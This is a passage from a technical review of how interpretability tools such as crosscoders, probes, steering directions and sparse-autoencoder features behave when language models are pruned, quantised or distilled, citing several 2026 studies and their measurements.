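The best length d for a contribution c is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative, where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, a contribution of 1.0 in the dense model gives a length of 0.75, while a contribution of 0.2 in the pruned model gives zero. In the crosscoder, pruning would then appear to have deleted a feature that it had only weakened. BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active instead of using this penalty, may avoid the problem.

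Crosscoders can also miss changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several kinds on ten models finetuned to behave differently in narrow ways. One BatchTopK crosscoder found features behind the new behaviour in five of the models, and another found them in four. The paper's own version, which reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the models being compared, succeeded in all ten.

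Most published uses of crosscoders compare a base model with a finetuned one, according to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). That paper extends the method to models with different architectures, which could help with structured pruning, where layers may change size or disappear. Each pair of models still needs its own crosscoder, as Gupte and colleagues point out. A crosscoder also does not show whether the networks use a shared feature in the same way, so the interventions are still necessary.

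### Evidence from quantisation and distillation

Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, has been tested in this way more than pruning has. Probes fitted before quantisation generally still work afterwards. In 840 quantised cases, Duan found that their AUC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.006, and none became unusable. Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, also tends to keep working. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) reports that steering fitted to the full-precision model removed about as much toxicity from 8-bit and 4-bit models as steering fitted to those models, with reductions of 88–92%.

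Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, estimated a new steering direction in each quantised model. The cosine similarity between the new and original directions was 0.989–0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945–0.990 at 4 bits. Yet at 4 bits, the score of one of their models, Mistral-7B, on maths problems fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. A stable direction therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has kept its abilities.

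Individual SAE features are less robust. With simple rounding, Duan found that 99% of Gemma-2-2B's active features survived at 8 bits, 81% at 7, 51% at 6 and 12% at 4. At 7 bits, perplexity improved by about 6% even though nearly a fifth of the features had degraded. A probe for a broad distinction can draw on many features, so it may keep working when each is slightly distorted.

A task that needs several features at once may be more fragile. If it needs ten and each works independently 95% of the time, all ten work at once only about 60% of the time. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) suggests this is why some small quantised models can still write rare words but no longer define them, though it has not tested this inside the models.

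The evidence conflicts on how far these results apply to pruning. Chhabra and Khalili found cosines of at least 0.99 for the refusal direction in quantised models, far above those in pruned ones, but they did not compare the two methods at equal levels of damage to the models. Duan compared 6-bit rounding with magnitude pruning at similar perplexity. The sets of features that did not survive each method had a Jaccard similarity of 0.79 in Gemma, compared with about 0.37 for random sets of the same sizes. This suggests that the amount of damage matters as well as the method.

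Duan's results also offer better evidence on rare features. Under both kinds of compression, features that were active more often were less likely to survive. A shared seed cannot explain this, because Duan used the same SAE before and after compression. Signal strength may explain it better. If compression adds independent noise with a variance of 1, a feature with a variance of 10 has a correlation of 0.95 with its original values, but one with a variance of 2 has a correlation of only 0.82. Duan excluded features active on 0.1% of tokens or fewer, so the result doesn't cover the rarest ones.

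Recovery training may be a greater risk to readings of the dense network than pruning itself, since finetuning disrupted Duan's probes far more often than quantisation did. However, Duan's finetuning taught the models new tasks, while recovery training is meant to restore old performance. Distillation that starts from the pruned parent's weights might therefore disturb the old representations less. If the new model is instead distilled from random weights, there would be no reason to expect the parent's neurons and directions to keep their meaning in it. There is little evidence on either case, and Gupte and colleagues leave distillation to future work.
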